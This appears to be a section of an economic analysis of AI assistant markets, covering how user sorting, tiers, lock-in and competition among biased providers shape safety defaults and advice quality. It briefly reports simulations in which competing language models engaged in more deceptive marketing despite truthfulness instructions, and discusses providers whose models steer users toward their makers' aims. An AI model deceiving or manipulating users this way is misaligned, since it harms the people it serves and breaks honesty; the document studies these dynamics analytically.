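If no users are refusal-averse, the provider will choose the safe default when just over 10% of its users are discerning, and the other 90% get it without asking. If 10% are refusal-averse, the required share of discerning users rises to 19%. Each additional percentage point of refusal-averse users raises it by nearly a point, because the provider loses almost as much when a refusal-averse user leaves as when a discerning user does.

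More generally, if each user is worth *m* and safety costs *c*, the condition is *s* > *c*/*m* + (1 − *c*/*m*)*t*. A price war that cut the provider's margin from 10 to 5 would double the required share to 20%, even with no refusal-averse users. Cheap subscriptions may please users while reducing how much the provider loses when one leaves.

The default in this example changes all at once, whereas the price of Armstrong's extra falls gradually as more buyers become informed. If the share of discerning users rises from 9% to 11%, the provider goes from doing nothing for them to protecting everyone. Real safeguards come in degrees, so a small minority might still lead a provider to adopt a cheap one.

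There is no good estimate of *t*. In the survey of technology enthusiasts by Awan and colleagues, 26 of 170 answers about frustrations (15.3%) were complaints about censorship, but people who complain about refusals won't necessarily leave over them. If 15.3% of a provider's users would leave over refusals, at least 24% would have to be discerning.

### Tiers, settings and age-based modes

The discerning minority protects others in this example because the provider can offer only one default. Suppose it can instead sell a safe version to discerning users and leave everyone else on the unsafe one. It earns 9 from each discerning user and 10 from each of the others:

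9*s* + 10(1 − *s*) = 10 − *s*.

Offering two versions earns the provider more than either single default would, as long as it has some users of both kinds. With 15% discerning users and no refusal-averse ones, the provider earns 8.5 per original user with the unsafe default, 9 with the safe one and 9.85 with two versions. Tiers therefore move 85% of its users from the safe version, which everyone would otherwise have received, to the unsafe one, and nobody leaves.

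Armstrong reaches the same conclusion about prices. If sellers can charge informed and uninformed buyers differently, the informed pay only what the product costs to supply and the uninformed pay the monopoly price, however many informed buyers there are. Sellers can do this without knowing which buyers are informed, by offering a fair contract alongside one with a low headline price and expensive extras. Each group then chooses the contract meant for it.

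Charging more for the safe version would make tiers even more profitable. In Mussa and Rosen's standard model, from *Monopoly and Product Quality*, one seller offers all buyers the same range of qualities and prices and lets them choose, and each better version costs more to make. Software is different because a company can pay once to develop the best version and then switch off features at almost no cost. *Screening in digital monopolies* (Dall'Ara and Sartori, 2026) shows that giving everyone the best version would then be most efficient, but a monopolist may deliberately give some buyers a worse one so that others will pay more for the best. The monopolist also invests too little in the best version.

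Once a provider has trained a model to be more accurate or handle distress better, it can give that model to all users at little extra cost. Suppose the safe version costs a single sum, equal to 1 per original user, however many people receive it. If nobody is refusal-averse and the provider cannot charge more for safety, it earns 9 whether it gives the safe version to everyone or only to discerning users, so it has no reason to withhold it from the rest. Monitoring each conversation, by contrast, costs more with every user added.

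Dall'Ara and Sartori find that a ban on tiers would give more buyers the best version but make that version worse. In their model, competition also lowers the best quality while spreading quality more widely, because a company cannot charge for anything a rival can supply. Competition might eventually move a common safety feature from paid plans to free ones. But the model assumes that every buyer prefers higher quality, so it fits accuracy and privacy better than refusals.

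AI products already treat some groups of users differently. For example, OpenAI does not train its models on business customers' conversations by default, while individual users have to turn training off themselves. The companies most likely to negotiate over confidentiality therefore have little reason to fight for a better consumer default.

Age-based modes can let a provider satisfy parents without restricting other adults as much. In September 2025, OpenAI introduced parental controls and announced that it was building a system to estimate users' ages. OpenAI would give a stricter version of ChatGPT to users estimated to be under 18 and to those whose age was unclear. The following month, its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced plans to loosen restrictions for verified adults.

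A separate mode for children can protect them better than a shared default could, because it can be strict without driving away adults. But parents who might have switched providers because of a permissive default no longer have to, so they put less pressure on the provider to keep the adult version safe. An adult in a mental health crisis could lose protection as a result.

A cautious default does not suit everyone, and settings let people choose for themselves. *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?* (2026), a paper on AI advice for autistic users, suggests a slider that would let users decide how far an assistant favours comfort and safety over new and challenging opportunities. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (2026) makes a broader case for tailoring, comparing it with a market in which each provider must follow one rule for all users. Users who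 know what they want may well gain from a choice of rules, but uninformed users gain less if they keep the provider's default.

Separate versions satisfy only users who want protection for themselves. Refusing to help with fraud protects few people if the fraudster can choose the permissive version, and a private mode doesn't address a user's objection to a military contract. Suppose again that 15% of users are discerning and none are refusal-averse, but that some discerning users would leave if the provider kept an unsafe version for anyone. If more than about 63% of discerning users would leave, a safe default for everyone is more profitable than two versions, so users who care about strangers can also protect other users.

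### When careful users gather at one provider

Competition can separate discerning users from the rest even if no company offers tiers. Suppose a provider has 1,000 users, of whom 120 are discerning and none are refusal-averse. It would earn 9,000 with the safe default and 8,800 with the unsafe one, so it chooses the safe one. A new company with a reputation for safety then attracts 40 of the discerning users, leaving the original provider with 960 users, of whom 80 (8.3%) are discerning. The provider would now earn 8,640 with the safe default and 8,800 with the unsafe one, so it switches to the unsafe one. The remaining 80 discerning users leave, and the other 880 users no longer have a safe assistant.

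Hirschman's railway lost its most demanding customers in a similar way. The 40 users who left first did nothing wrong, and each may have become a little safer. They had no reason to consider how leaving would affect the default for those who stayed.

Sorting does raise the average when discerning users were too few to influence the shared default. If only 50 of the 1,000 users had been discerning, the original provider would have chosen the unsafe default anyway. A safer rival would then help those 50 without harming the rest.

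Average safety may also rise when refusal-averse users leave. Suppose 150 of a provider's 1,000 users are discerning and 100 are refusal-averse. The provider would need more than 190 discerning users to make a safe default profitable, so it chooses an unsafe one. If all 100 refusal-averse users move to a more permissive rival, 150 discerning users out of 900 are enough to make the safe default profitable, and those 900 people get a safe assistant. But if the 100 who left include people planning fraud, the average is a poor measure of the danger to everyone else.

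Sorting does not necessarily reduce the total that providers are willing to spend on safety. If no users are refusal-averse, a provider will spend up to 10*s* per user, where *s* is the share of users who are discerning, before it does better by letting the discerning users leave. If 120 of its 1,000 users are discerning, it will spend up to 1.2 per user, or 1,200 in total. A provider serving only those 120 would spend up to 10 on each, which is also 1,200, but only they would benefit. Spreading the money across everyone is better if cheap safeguards prevent most harm. Concentrating it may be better if a safeguard works only after a large investment, and rivals might later copy that safeguard.

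The evidence that users are sorting themselves is thin. Zou found that Claude's users trust it much more than non-users do, which fits this pattern, but using Claude may have created that trust. In the survey by Awan and colleagues, Claude's users said their main reasons for adopting it were its suitability for their work, the quality of its answers and word of mouth. The questionnaire did not offer safety or privacy as a reason, so it could not have detected many discerning users.

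The survey has better evidence that users who dislike refusals are switching assistants. "Censorship/content policy alignment" was the most important reason for using Grok, scoring 3.69 out of 5, and complaints about censorship were disproportionately about ChatGPT and Claude. Awan and colleagues interpret the Grok rating as a sign that it attracts people who find other assistants too restrictive. However, only 26 people rated Grok, and someone who wanted strict rules could also have called content policy important.

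### Users who cannot move or do not know

The calculations so far assume that every discerning user learns of unsafe behaviour and can leave. Let *k* be the share of would-be leavers who are able to move, which depends on switching costs. Let *d* be the chance that a discerning user learns of unsafe behaviour, which depends on how visible it is. The unsafe default now earns 10(1 − *skd*) per original user and the safe one 9(1 − *tk*), so safety pays when

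*s* · *k* · *d* > 0.1 + 0.9 · *t* · *k*.

Refusals are visible to the person refused, so *d* does not appear next to *t*. Someone who asks for help with a violent story and gets a lecture knows at once what they have lost to the safeguard. However, a discerning user may never learn that the provider shortened its testing or weakened a safeguard against cyberattacks.

Dividing both sides by *k* and *d* gives the share of discerning users that the provider must have:

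*s* > 0.1/(*kd*) + 0.9*t*/*d*.

| Able to move (*k*) | Learn of unsafe behaviour (*d*) | Discerning share needed if *t* = 0 | Discerning share needed if *t* = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 10% | 19% |
| 50% | 100% | 20% | 29% |
| 100% | 50% | 20% | 38% |
| 50% | 50% | 40% | 58% |
| 50% | 25% | 80% | impossible |

When there are refusal-averse users, halving *d* does more damage than halving *k*. Lock-in (low *k*) holds back both groups, so it leaves the balance between them unchanged and only makes the cost of the safeguard harder to recover. Ignorance (low *d*) holds back only discerning users. Making it easier to switch therefore helps less when most users can't tell which provider is safer. With 10% refusal-averse users and *d* at 25%, the required share is 76% even if everyone can move freely.

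The formula uses the same *k* for both groups, which may overstate the influence of discerning users. If refusal-averse users are mostly enthusiasts who already have accounts with several providers, they can leave more easily than a worried parent who has only ever used ChatGPT. The provider would then need an even larger share of discerning users.

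## Whether competition among misaligned providers can serve users well

A provider may care about more than revenue. A company that sells medicines might want its assistant to recommend them, and an owner with strong political views might want users to vote a certain way. Such an assistant is misaligned with its users, meaning that its maker's goals for them (or the model's own) differ from what is best for them.

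In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025) proved that even when every assistant on the market is misaligned, a user can do nearly as well as with a perfectly aligned one, as long as the providers' biases differ enough to cancel out. Four of the same researchers extended the result to many users with different aims in *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (February 2026). Both proofs rest on assumptions that fit honest advice much better than they fit refusals or safety testing.

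### One user and several providers

In the 2025 model, a user called Alice must choose an action without knowing some fact that decides which action is best. She might be a doctor choosing a drug without knowing exactly what is wrong with the patient. The assistants have information about that fact. In the version closest to today's market, events happen in this order:

1. Each provider commits to a conversation rule, which fixes how its assistant will reply to anything Alice writes. In practice this is the trained model together with its safeguards.
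2. Alice learns what all the rules are and picks the assistant that will serve her best on average.
3. She talks with it and acts on what she has learned.
4. Alice and all the providers receive payoffs that depend on her action and on the unknown fact.

Providers that Alice did not pick also gain or lose from her action, just as a drug company profits from a prescription whichever assistant suggested it. Nobody pays for an assistant in this model. A set of rules is an equilibrium if no provider could do better by changing only its own rule.

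Let *u*(*a*, *y*) be Alice's utility, a number between 0 and 1 for how well action *a* turns out for her when the unknown fact is *y*. Let *U*<sub>j</sub>(*a*, *y*) be the utility of provider *j*. The providers satisfy the market alignment condition if there are weights *w*<sub>j</sub>, none of them negative, and a constant *c* such that

|Σ<sub>j</sub> *w*<sub>j</sub> *U*<sub>j</sub>(*a*, *y*) + *c* − *u*(*a*, *y*)| ≤ ε

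for every action and every possible fact. Some mixture of the providers' aims must therefore match Alice's aims to within a small error ε.

An arrow on a map can represent each party's aims. Alice wants to go north, one provider wants to go north-west and the other north-east. Equal parts of the providers' arrows add up to north, so the condition holds even though neither provider shares Alice's aim. If the providers instead want to go north-east and east, no mixture of their arrows points north, because both point east of north.

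Collina and colleagues give the example of drug companies that sponsor AI medical assistants. Suppose two companies each value a treatment at its benefit to the patient, plus 0.2 if it is the company's own drug. If the doctor must prescribe one of the two drugs, the average of the companies' values is the patient's benefit plus 0.1 whichever she picks, so the biases cancel exactly and the average ranks the drugs by patient benefit alone.

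If the doctor can also prescribe nothing, the average is the patient's benefit plus 0.1 for either drug, and the patient's benefit alone for no drug. Equal weights then leave an error of 0.05 because both companies are biased toward prescribing something, a shared defect of the kind Hirschman described.

If the condition holds, Alice's utility in every equilibrium is at least *U*\* − 2ε, where *U*\* is what she would get from a provider that wanted exactly what she wants. In the example with the third option, the theorem no longer rules out a loss of up to 0.1.

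### Opposite biases are not enough

The providers must also respond to one another. Collina and colleagues show this with an example in which a judge hears a prosecutor and a defence lawyer, who both know whether the defendant is guilty. Two-thirds of defendants are guilty.

| Verdict | Judge's payoff | Prosecutor's payoff | Defence lawyer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convict a guilty defendant | 2 | 2 | 0 |
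| Acquit a guilty defendant | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Convict an innocent defendant | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Acquit an innocent defendant | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The judge's payoff is always the sum of the two lawyers' payoffs, so the condition holds exactly. But suppose each lawyer acts as if the judge will hear no one else. The prosecutor reveals nothing, because a judge who knows only that there is a two-thirds chance of guilt will convict. The defence lawyer calls every innocent defendant innocent, along with half of the guilty ones, the most he can include while the judge still acquits the people he calls innocent. The judge's average payoff is then 5/3, when it could have been 2.

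The prosecutor earns 2/3 in this situation. If he took account of the defence lawyer, he would see that always revealing the truth would earn him 4/3, so he would do that and the judge would get her 2. A user who consults several biased assistants is therefore sure to benefit only if their makers are competing to influence her.

Biases might also cancel by luck. Suppose that each company tries to build a perfectly aligned model and misses in a random direction. Collina and colleagues prove that the average of *k* such models is within ε of Alice's utility everywhere, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

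*k* > [ln(2*AY*) − ln δ] / (2ε²),

where *A* is the number of possible actions and *Y* the number of possible facts. With ten of each, a tolerance of 0.1 and a 95% chance of success, the formula asks for 415 models. Only a handful of companies train leading assistants. They also use similar data and methods, so their errors probably lean the same way more often than independent errors would.

### Many users with different aims

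Real users have different utility functions. In the February 2026 model, each user chooses a provider and an action, and each provider cares about what all the users do. The paper compares two kinds of market. In one, a provider can give each user a personal conversation rule, as an assistant might when it remembers earlier conversations. In the other, each provider has one rule for everybody, as with an open model that anyone can download.

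They define two versions of market alignment. Weak Market Alignment has two parts:

- Each provider's utility is approximately a sum of separate interests in separate users: *U*<sub>j</sub> ≈ Σ<sub>i</sub> λ<sub>ji</sub> *F*<sub>ji</sub>(*a*<sub>i</sub>, *y*) + constant. Here *F*<sub>ji</sub> is how much provider *j* likes what user *i* does, and λ<sub>ji</sub> is how much it cares about that user. The error is at most ε<sub>P</sub>.
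- Each user's utility is approximately a mixture of the providers' interests in that user: *u*<sub>i</sub> ≈ Σ<sub>j</sub> *w*<sub>ji</sub> *F*<sub>ji</sub>(*a*<sub>i</sub>, *y*) + constant, with no negative weights. The error is at most ε<sub>U</sub>.

Under Strong Market Alignment, each provider's utility is a mixture of the users' utilities, again with no negative weights, so no provider wants any user to do badly. The two drug companies satisfy the weak condition when every doctor must choose one of their drugs, but they fail the strong one because each company also wants sales that don't benefit the doctors.

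Whichever condition is used, only some of the providers have to meet it, so a company with hostile aims can enter the market without invalidating the guarantee, provided that enough of the others still balance one another. However, the weak condition excludes some ordinary motives. For example, a company that mainly fears one scandal, and would lose little more from a second, fails the condition because its interests are not a sum of separate interests in each user.

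### Why a badly served user attracts a better offer

With personal rules, Weak Market Alignment is enough to protect every user in every equilibrium. The benchmark for this protection is what a user would get from a provider that fully shared her aims but knew only what every member of the aligned group knows. If only one company knows about a drug's side effect, the theorem does not guarantee that Alice will hear of it.

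The proof is easiest to follow when the errors are zero. Suppose the market is in equilibrium and Alice is doing worse than the benchmark.

1. Any provider in the aligned group could offer Alice the ideal rule. It would beat everything else available to her, so she would choose it.
2. The offer is personal, so the other users see no change and go on acting as before. Only the provider's interest in Alice's actions is affected.
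3. Because the market is in equilibrium, no provider can gain by making this offer. Each provider must therefore like Alice's present actions at least as much as those she would take under the ideal rule.
4. Alice's utility is a mixture of those same interests, with no negative weights. Adding them up shows that she must like her present situation at least as much as the ideal one, which contradicts the starting point.

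At least one provider would gain by treating Alice better. Suppose the first drug company's assistant always recommends its own drug, and the average benefit to patients is 0.70. The first company's utility is then 0.90 and the second's is 0.70. An ideal assistant would recommend each drug to half of the patients and raise the benefit to 0.75, giving each company 0.85. The first company would lose 0.05, but the second would gain 0.15, so the second company offers Alice the ideal assistant and she accepts.

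When the errors are not zero, the guarantee for user *i* becomes

utility ≥ benchmark − 2ε<sub>U</sub> − 2ε<sub>P</sub> Σ<sub>j</sub> (*w*<sub>ji</sub>/λ<sub>ji</sub>).

The last term grows as λ<sub>ji</sub> shrinks, so the guarantee is weakest for the users providers care about least. Suppose one provider has a weight of 1 and ε<sub>P</sub> is 0.01. If λ is 0.5, that term reduces the user's utility by at most 0.04. If λ is 0.02, the term reaches 1, which is the whole range of possible utility, so the theorem provides no guarantee.

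*Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* compares this result with a 1988 finding by the economists Thisse and Vives. When rival companies can set a separate price for each customer, they compete for every customer individually and drive prices down to cost. They would all earn more if none of them could set individual prices.

### One policy for everybody

The guarantee can fail completely when each provider must use a single rule. The researchers prove this with an example of two users and two providers. Ten possible facts are equally likely, and only the providers know which is true. A user gets 0.9 for naming the true one and 0.1 for doing nothing. A blind guess earns 0.09 on average, so an uninformed user does nothing.

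Provider 1 gets 1/3 if user 1 names the right fact and 2/3 if user 2 does nothing. Provider 2 gets 1/3 if user 2 names the right fact and 2/3 if user 1 does nothing. These payoffs satisfy Weak Market Alignment exactly.

| What the assistants reveal | Provider 1 | Provider 2 | User 1 | User 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Provider 1 informs user 1 only | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
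| Each provider informs the user it favours | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Everything, to both users | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

If each provider has one rule for everybody, it cannot inform one user without informing the other. A provider that switched from silence to revealing everything would lower its payoff from 2/3 to 1/3. Partial answers do not help either, because a provider whose answers lead the users to act with probability *p* earns at most 2/3 − *p*/3. Both providers therefore stay silent, and each user loses 0.8 as a result.

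With personal rules, the providers no longer both stay silent. Provider 1 can raise its payoff from 2/3 to 1 by informing only user 1. That leaves provider 2 with nothing, so it informs user 2 and gets 1/3. Both users are now well served, and each provider earns half of what it earned when both stayed silent.

The theorem shows that a bad equilibrium can exist under a shared policy, not that it will occur. Full disclosure by both providers is also an equilibrium in this example, because users can still get the answer from one provider if the other withholds it. But both providers earn more when both withhold it, so they have good reason to avoid disclosure if they can.

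A single default policy for all users can let careful users protect careless ones. In Collina et al.'s model, however, every user is careful, so nobody needs that protection, and a shared policy only prevents providers from competing for each user individually. Whether users are better served by a shared policy or by individual competition therefore depends heavily on how many of them know what they are getting.

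Under Strong Market Alignment, the shared policy can still work. If a provider can reveal everything it knows, full disclosure is the best rule for every user, so a provider that wants no user to do badly has no reason to hold anything back. When no single rule suits everyone, a provider can use its first message to ask what kind of user it is dealing with, then follow the rule that suits that kind. This uses one round of conversation, so the guarantee is slightly lower. Users have no reason to lie, because an honest answer gets them the rule they like best.

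### When a new user arrives

The balance among providers might not last as the market grows. But if a new user joins under personal rules, existing users keep exactly the guarantees they had, whatever the new user prefers and whatever the providers want from her. The offer that would win Alice over is still available and still changes nobody else's behaviour.

With a shared policy, the newcomer can make everyone worse off. In the paper's example, one provider serves one user, who can either say which of two equally likely facts is true or decline to answer. Her payoff is 1 for a right answer and 2/3 for declining. The provider's payoff is 1/2 when she is right and 1/3 when she declines, so it tells her the truth.

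Then a second user arrives. Half of the provider's payoff now depends on her not answering, and its stake in the first user falls by half. If it tells both users the truth, it gets 1/4. If it tells them nothing, neither answers and it gets 1/6 + 1/2 = 2/3. It therefore tells them nothing, and the first user's utility falls from 1 to 2/3.

The newcomer wants exactly what the first user wants, and the problem comes from what the provider wants from her. The example has only one provider, so it illustrates a risk of shared policies but gives little evidence about competition. A truthful rival would have kept both users informed.

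### Tests on opinions, films and moral judgements

Nobody has measured the real aims of OpenAI or Google well enough to test the market alignment condition directly. The study instead tested whether mixtures of language models' answers can match people's answers.

The February 2026 paper used OpinionQA, a collection of survey answers from Americans and from language models. Demographic groups represented the users, and language models represented the providers. A group's utility for an answer was the share of its members who chose it, and a model's was the probability it assigned to that answer. The questions came from two Pew surveys, one from 2017 on gender and health and one from 2021 on the economy and democracy. The researchers fitted the weights on some questions and checked them on others.

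Mixtures of models matched the groups' opinions substantially better than the best single model did. Adding more models improved the match, though by less each time. The error for the groups that were hardest to match was 5% to 20% above the average. Among political groups, people who called themselves very conservative were always the hardest to match.

Strong Market Alignment was harder to satisfy, with a fitting error 30% to 40% larger. Under a shared policy, the guarantee also depends on λ\*, the weight a user gets from the provider that cares most about her, because she can lose up to 2ε/λ\*. With a single model, 1/λ\* for the worst-served political group ranged from about 7 to more than 10,000. The guarantee is only useful if ε is below about 0.07 when 1/λ\* is 7, and below 0.00005 when it is 10,000. Adding one or two more models cut 1/λ\* by orders of magnitude, although religious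 groups needed four or five models in all.

The earlier tests by Collina and colleagues also support this. They gave a small OpenAI model 100 differently worded instructions for judging 1,000 moral scenarios, and used its judgements under the original wording as the "user". The best weighted mixture of these versions matched the user's judgements with about 52% less error than the best single version. In predicting people's average film ratings, the reduction was about 75%. The weights matter, since a simple average of the versions did worse on films than the best single one.

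These results show that answers from different models can vary in ways that cancel out. But the models were not competing for users, and a model's answers about gender or films may have little to do with what its maker wants from users. The guarantees also depend on the worst error over all actions and facts, whereas the researchers measured the average error, which can be much smaller.

Collina and colleagues also computed equilibria for small invented markets with up to six providers. The user did at least as well as the theorem predicts, and often better. Adding a second provider usually helped the user significantly. According to the conference version of *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, competition did not always help when the alignment condition failed.

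### Safe advice and safe defaults

The theorems compare the market with an assistant whose goals exactly match the user's. Such an assistant is safe when the user is a patient who wants honest medical advice, but it would also help a user who wants to rob a bank.

Suppose the ten facts in the example are possible flaws in a bank's software, and the users are thieves looking for the real one. The silence that counts as a market failure is then a refusal to help them, and competition helps the thieves by ending it. Their wishes must still meet the alignment condition, but one provider with an interest in their success is enough for that. The model does not count harm to people outside the conversation. The theorems therefore give some reason to expect competition to limit biased or manipulative advice, but no reason to expect it to preserve refusals that protect other people.

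The assistants in these models also only talk, so all harm comes through what users decide to do. The theory therefore doesn't cover an AI agent that damages a stranger's computer while carrying out a task. It also doesn't cover a company's decisions about how long to test an AI model or whether to sign a military contract, unless those decisions affect the assistant's conversations with users.

The result also assumes that any provider in the aligned group could supply the ideal rule if it wanted to. This is reasonable when the problem is a drug company's greed, but less so when companies do not know how to train the model they want, as with the untrustworthy behaviour that both OpenAI and Anthropic have struggled to remove. Although Collina and colleagues discuss models that are misaligned by accident, they treat the model itself as the player, one that could serve Alice perfectly but has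 other aims. Their result does not apply to a company that wants to offer a better assistant but cannot build one.

The theory assumes that providers lose nothing by behaving better. If following the ideal rule lowered each provider's utility by κ, the single-user proof would still work, but the guarantee would fall to *U*\* − 2ε − κ. Providers would probably still make improvements to advice that lowered their utility only slightly, but they would not adopt a safeguard if the loss exceeded the value any of them places on Alice's outcome.

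*Market Games for Generative Models* (2026) describes a market in which each platform tries to win as many users as it can, but can only choose among models that other companies have already built. Adding platforms or models to this market does not necessarily make users better off, because the platforms may all choose the same model, or a set of models that serves some users badly. In the proofs by Collina and her co-authors, by contrast, someone can always design and offer an assistant for those users. Which account is more realistic depends on how easily a provider can change its model's behaviour for a neglected group.

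### What users must be able to do

Alice has to know how each assistant behaves before she picks one. Collina and colleagues suggest that she can learn this from her own experience and from other people's. That is plausible for the tone of the answers but less so for a subtle bias in medical advice, which she may be unable to detect even after following the advice. Personal rules make the problem worse, because a reviewer who tests ChatGPT sees the rule that OpenAI has chosen for the reviewer, which may differ from the one it has chosen for Alice. Other people's experience is therefore least useful to her in the market that, in theory, protects her best.

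Alice also has to draw the right conclusions from what the assistant tells her. In another version of the 2025 model, she reports her beliefs honestly and is more likely to choose a good action than a bad one, but does not always choose the best. She still does nearly as well as possible if her information and the assistant's overlap in a suitable way and they talk for long enough. By the paper's formula, even with only two actions to choose from, they need 60 trillion rounds of conversation to reduce her error in judging the actions to 0.1, with a 10% chance of failure. Real conversations might need far fewer rounds, but the theorem does not show that they do.

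Competition can also reward a provider for exploiting users' mistakes. *Moloch's Bargain* describes simulations in which language models competed for customers, voters and social media audiences. A 6.3% increase in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. The simulated audiences evidently did not judge as perfectly as the theorems require.

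Finally, Alice must be willing to move for any improvement, however small. If she moves only for a gain of more than *s*, the single-user proof guarantees her *U*\* minus the larger of *s* and 2ε. If *s* is 0.3, her provider may be able to keep her while serving her 0.3 worse than an aligned provider would. Personal rules could also raise *s*, because an assistant that has learned a lot about Alice is harder to replace.

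## Switching costs and lock-in

Anyone can open a rival assistant in a new browser tab, but a long-standing user may have years of conversations with the old one, links to their email, a subscription and a set of habits. Whatever they lose of this by moving is their switching cost. If that cost keeps them with a provider they would otherwise leave, economists call the result lock-in.

### Bargains first, rip-offs later

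Klemperer (2005), in *Network Effects and Switching Costs*, argues that switching costs give a seller power over its buyers when contracts don't fix future prices and quality. An AI subscription fixes the price for a month or a year, but the provider can change the model and its safeguards in the meantime.

Farrell and Klemperer (2006), in *Coordination and Lock-In*, set out a simple model with two companies and two periods. Suppose either company spends $20 per period to serve a user, and switching would cost the user $5. In the second period his current company can charge just under $25, because its rival cannot profitably go below $20 and he would lose $5 by moving. Both companies foresee this profit, so in the first period they bid the price down to $15 to win him. If *c*<sub>1</sub> and *c*<sub>2</sub> are the costs of serving him and *L* is his switching cost, the prices are

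*p*<sub>1</sub> = *c*<sub>1</sub> − *L* and *p*<sub>2</sub> = *c*<sub>2</sub> + *L*.

*L* cancels out of the total. The user pays $40 over the two periods, as he would if switching were free.

Farrell and Klemperer think switching costs usually keep prices up in real markets, because companies concentrate on their existing customers and make less effort to win over their rivals' customers. In most models and in the few laboratory experiments, switching costs raise profits, although Klemperer admits that there is little convincing evidence from real markets. *Bargains Followed by Bargains* (2016) argues that switching costs can make a market more competitive when companies compete over many periods, because they must keep attracting new customers while they profit from old ones.

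### When safeguards erode

A provider can also exploit a locked-in user by lowering quality. Suppose $2 of the $20 pays for a safeguard that the user values at $4. If the provider can raise its price freely, it will keep the safeguard and charge $25, for a profit of $5. Without the safeguard, it could charge only $21 and would earn $3. But if the price has to stay at $20, the provider earns nothing with the safeguard and $2 without it. The user loses $4 in value, less than the $5 it would cost him to switch, so he stays.

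Lock-in threatens safeguards most where providers cannot easily raise prices, as with free users. To earn more from these users without charging them, a provider has to show them advertisements, make more use of their data or spend less on serving them.

Safety may be weak even at launch, because companies compete for new users with whatever those users notice, which may be free messages or a more capable model rather than safety. These early benefits also compensate only the users who receive them. A user might accept a year of generous free access followed by laxer safeguards, but the victim of a fraud that the old safeguards would have stopped gets nothing in return.

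New users give locked-in users some protection. If both groups get the same default safeguards, a provider that weakens them may put off the newcomers it is trying to attract. This protection is weakest at a company with many existing users and few new ones. Klemperer calls the equivalent for prices the "fat-cat" effect. When each company must charge all its customers the same price, the company with the most customers charges more because it has more to gain from its existing ones. By the same reasoning, OpenAI would have more to gain than a smaller rival from weakening ChatGPT's safeguards, and its incentive to do so would grow as fewer new users remained to attract.

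The fat-cat effect also lets small companies grow by attracting people who have not yet chosen a provider. A safer newcomer will find it harder to win ChatGPT's existing users, because it must offer them enough to outweigh their switching costs. Crémer and his co-authors show that when these costs vary between customers, even those who can switch easily are valuable to the established company, because they make it more expensive for entrants to win the others.

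This argument extends a theory about prices to safety. It would be hard to test, because a provider that relaxes its safeguards may be exploiting locked-in users or trying to please people who dislike refusals.

### What ties users to an assistant

Memory is the most discussed source of lock-in. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude can all store facts about a user and draw on earlier conversations. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, lists chat history first among the switching costs that protect American AI companies, because it and the personalisation built on it are hard to transfer to another assistant.

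Buttle (2025), in *Publishers will lose out if generative AI becomes another duopoly*, argues that Google and OpenAI added personal features partly to create switching costs. He compares an AI assistant to a human one whom an executive keeps for decades because she knows his partner's birthday and his favourite restaurants. Buttle writes on behalf of publishers, who would get better terms if AI companies competed harder. He accepts that memory also improves the answers, so companies would have reason to build it even if it didn't discourage users from leaving. Whatever the motive, switching becomes harder with use, especially for people who have confided a lot in their assistant.

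Links to other services have a similar effect. Gemini can use a person's Gmail, Photos and search history with their permission. A rival may be able to connect to the same mailbox, but the user has to set up the connection and trust another company with their mail. In March 2026, Google made these links free for all Gemini users in the United States, which gave people who used them more to lose by leaving. The same monthly update announced tools for importing memories from other assistants, which make it easier to switch to Gemini (Google, 2026).

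A prepaid plan is what Farrell and Klemperer call a contractual switching cost. A user who has paid for a year without the option of a refund loses the remaining months by leaving. The provider already has the money, so it loses no revenue until the renewal date, and it no longer has to pay for answering that user. Annual plans can therefore delay the financial warning that a provider is supposed to get when users leave.

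People whose phones come with an assistant don't have to choose one. They can usually install another in a minute, but they may have to change phones to get rid of one that is part of the operating system. Few people switch between iPhone and Android. Buttle cites a finding by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority that, among recent phone buyers, only 8% of iPhone users had switched from Android and 5% of Android users had switched from an iPhone.

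Habit can keep people from switching even when they have nothing to transfer. Farrell and Klemperer describe a study of breakfast cereal in which households behaved as if changing brands cost them $3.43, more than the price of any brand. In another study, an estimated 72% of television viewers behaved as if they faced switching costs when changing channels. Habit may likewise keep people from using another AI assistant, even when they only have to open a browser tab.

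Awan and colleagues surveyed technology enthusiasts and found that ChatGPT was the first AI assistant for 72% of its users. Those users rated it 4.16 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.82 among users who had started with another assistant. Awan and colleagues suggest that people judge ChatGPT more kindly if it set their expectations. Farrell and Klemperer likewise cite psychologists who found that people come to prefer products they have already chosen. But some people who started with ChatGPT and disliked it had probably left before the survey, which would also raise the average rating from those who remained.

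Some people also become attached to an assistant. Awan and colleagues cite interviews with 18 users of the companion chatbot Replika, whose relationships with it began in curiosity and developed as they told it about themselves. A rival can copy the facts a user has shared, but the user may not feel that he is talking to the same companion. Hirschman thought that loyalty could help a company improve, because loyal customers complain before they leave. But an attached user may complain about a safeguard that makes the companion more distant.

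### How many people use several assistants

People who already use a second assistant can switch most easily, because they have an account and know how it works. Economists call using more than one competing service multi-homing, and estimates of how common it is vary widely. Of 170 active users in the survey by Awan and colleagues, 82.4% had used at least two assistants and 52.9% had used at least three. In autumn 2026, the newsletter Big Technology published figures from the analytics firm Apptopia in which more than 80% of users actively used just one chatbot and another 10% used two.

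Part of the gap comes from differences between the samples. Awan and colleagues recruited through professional networks and Reddit forums about AI and productivity. About 80% of their respondents used AI chat daily, and 28% were software developers. Such people often enjoy comparing models, while most people who use a chatbot for recipes or homework have little reason to try another.

The survey also asked about a long period. Respondents ticked every assistant they had actively used in the past six months, so someone who tried DeepSeek for a week in August and then went back to ChatGPT counted as a user of both. Analytics firms usually measure activity over a day or a month. Suppose that each ChatGPT user has a 15% chance of also using a rival in any given month, and that the months are independent. In a single month, 15% of them use two assistants. Over six months, the share is

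1 − 0.85<sup>6</sup> = 62%.

The same behaviour can therefore look like loyalty over one month and like constant experimentation over six.

App data can also miss people who use one assistant on their phone and another in a browser at work. It could miss many of them, since Claude's website had 111 million unique visitors in August 2026, according to figures Big Technology obtained from the analytics firm Similarweb.

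Apptopia's figure is probably more accurate for the general public, though it may be too low. The figure from Awan and colleagues describes enthusiasts, who may still matter out of proportion to their number if they pay more or advise their friends.

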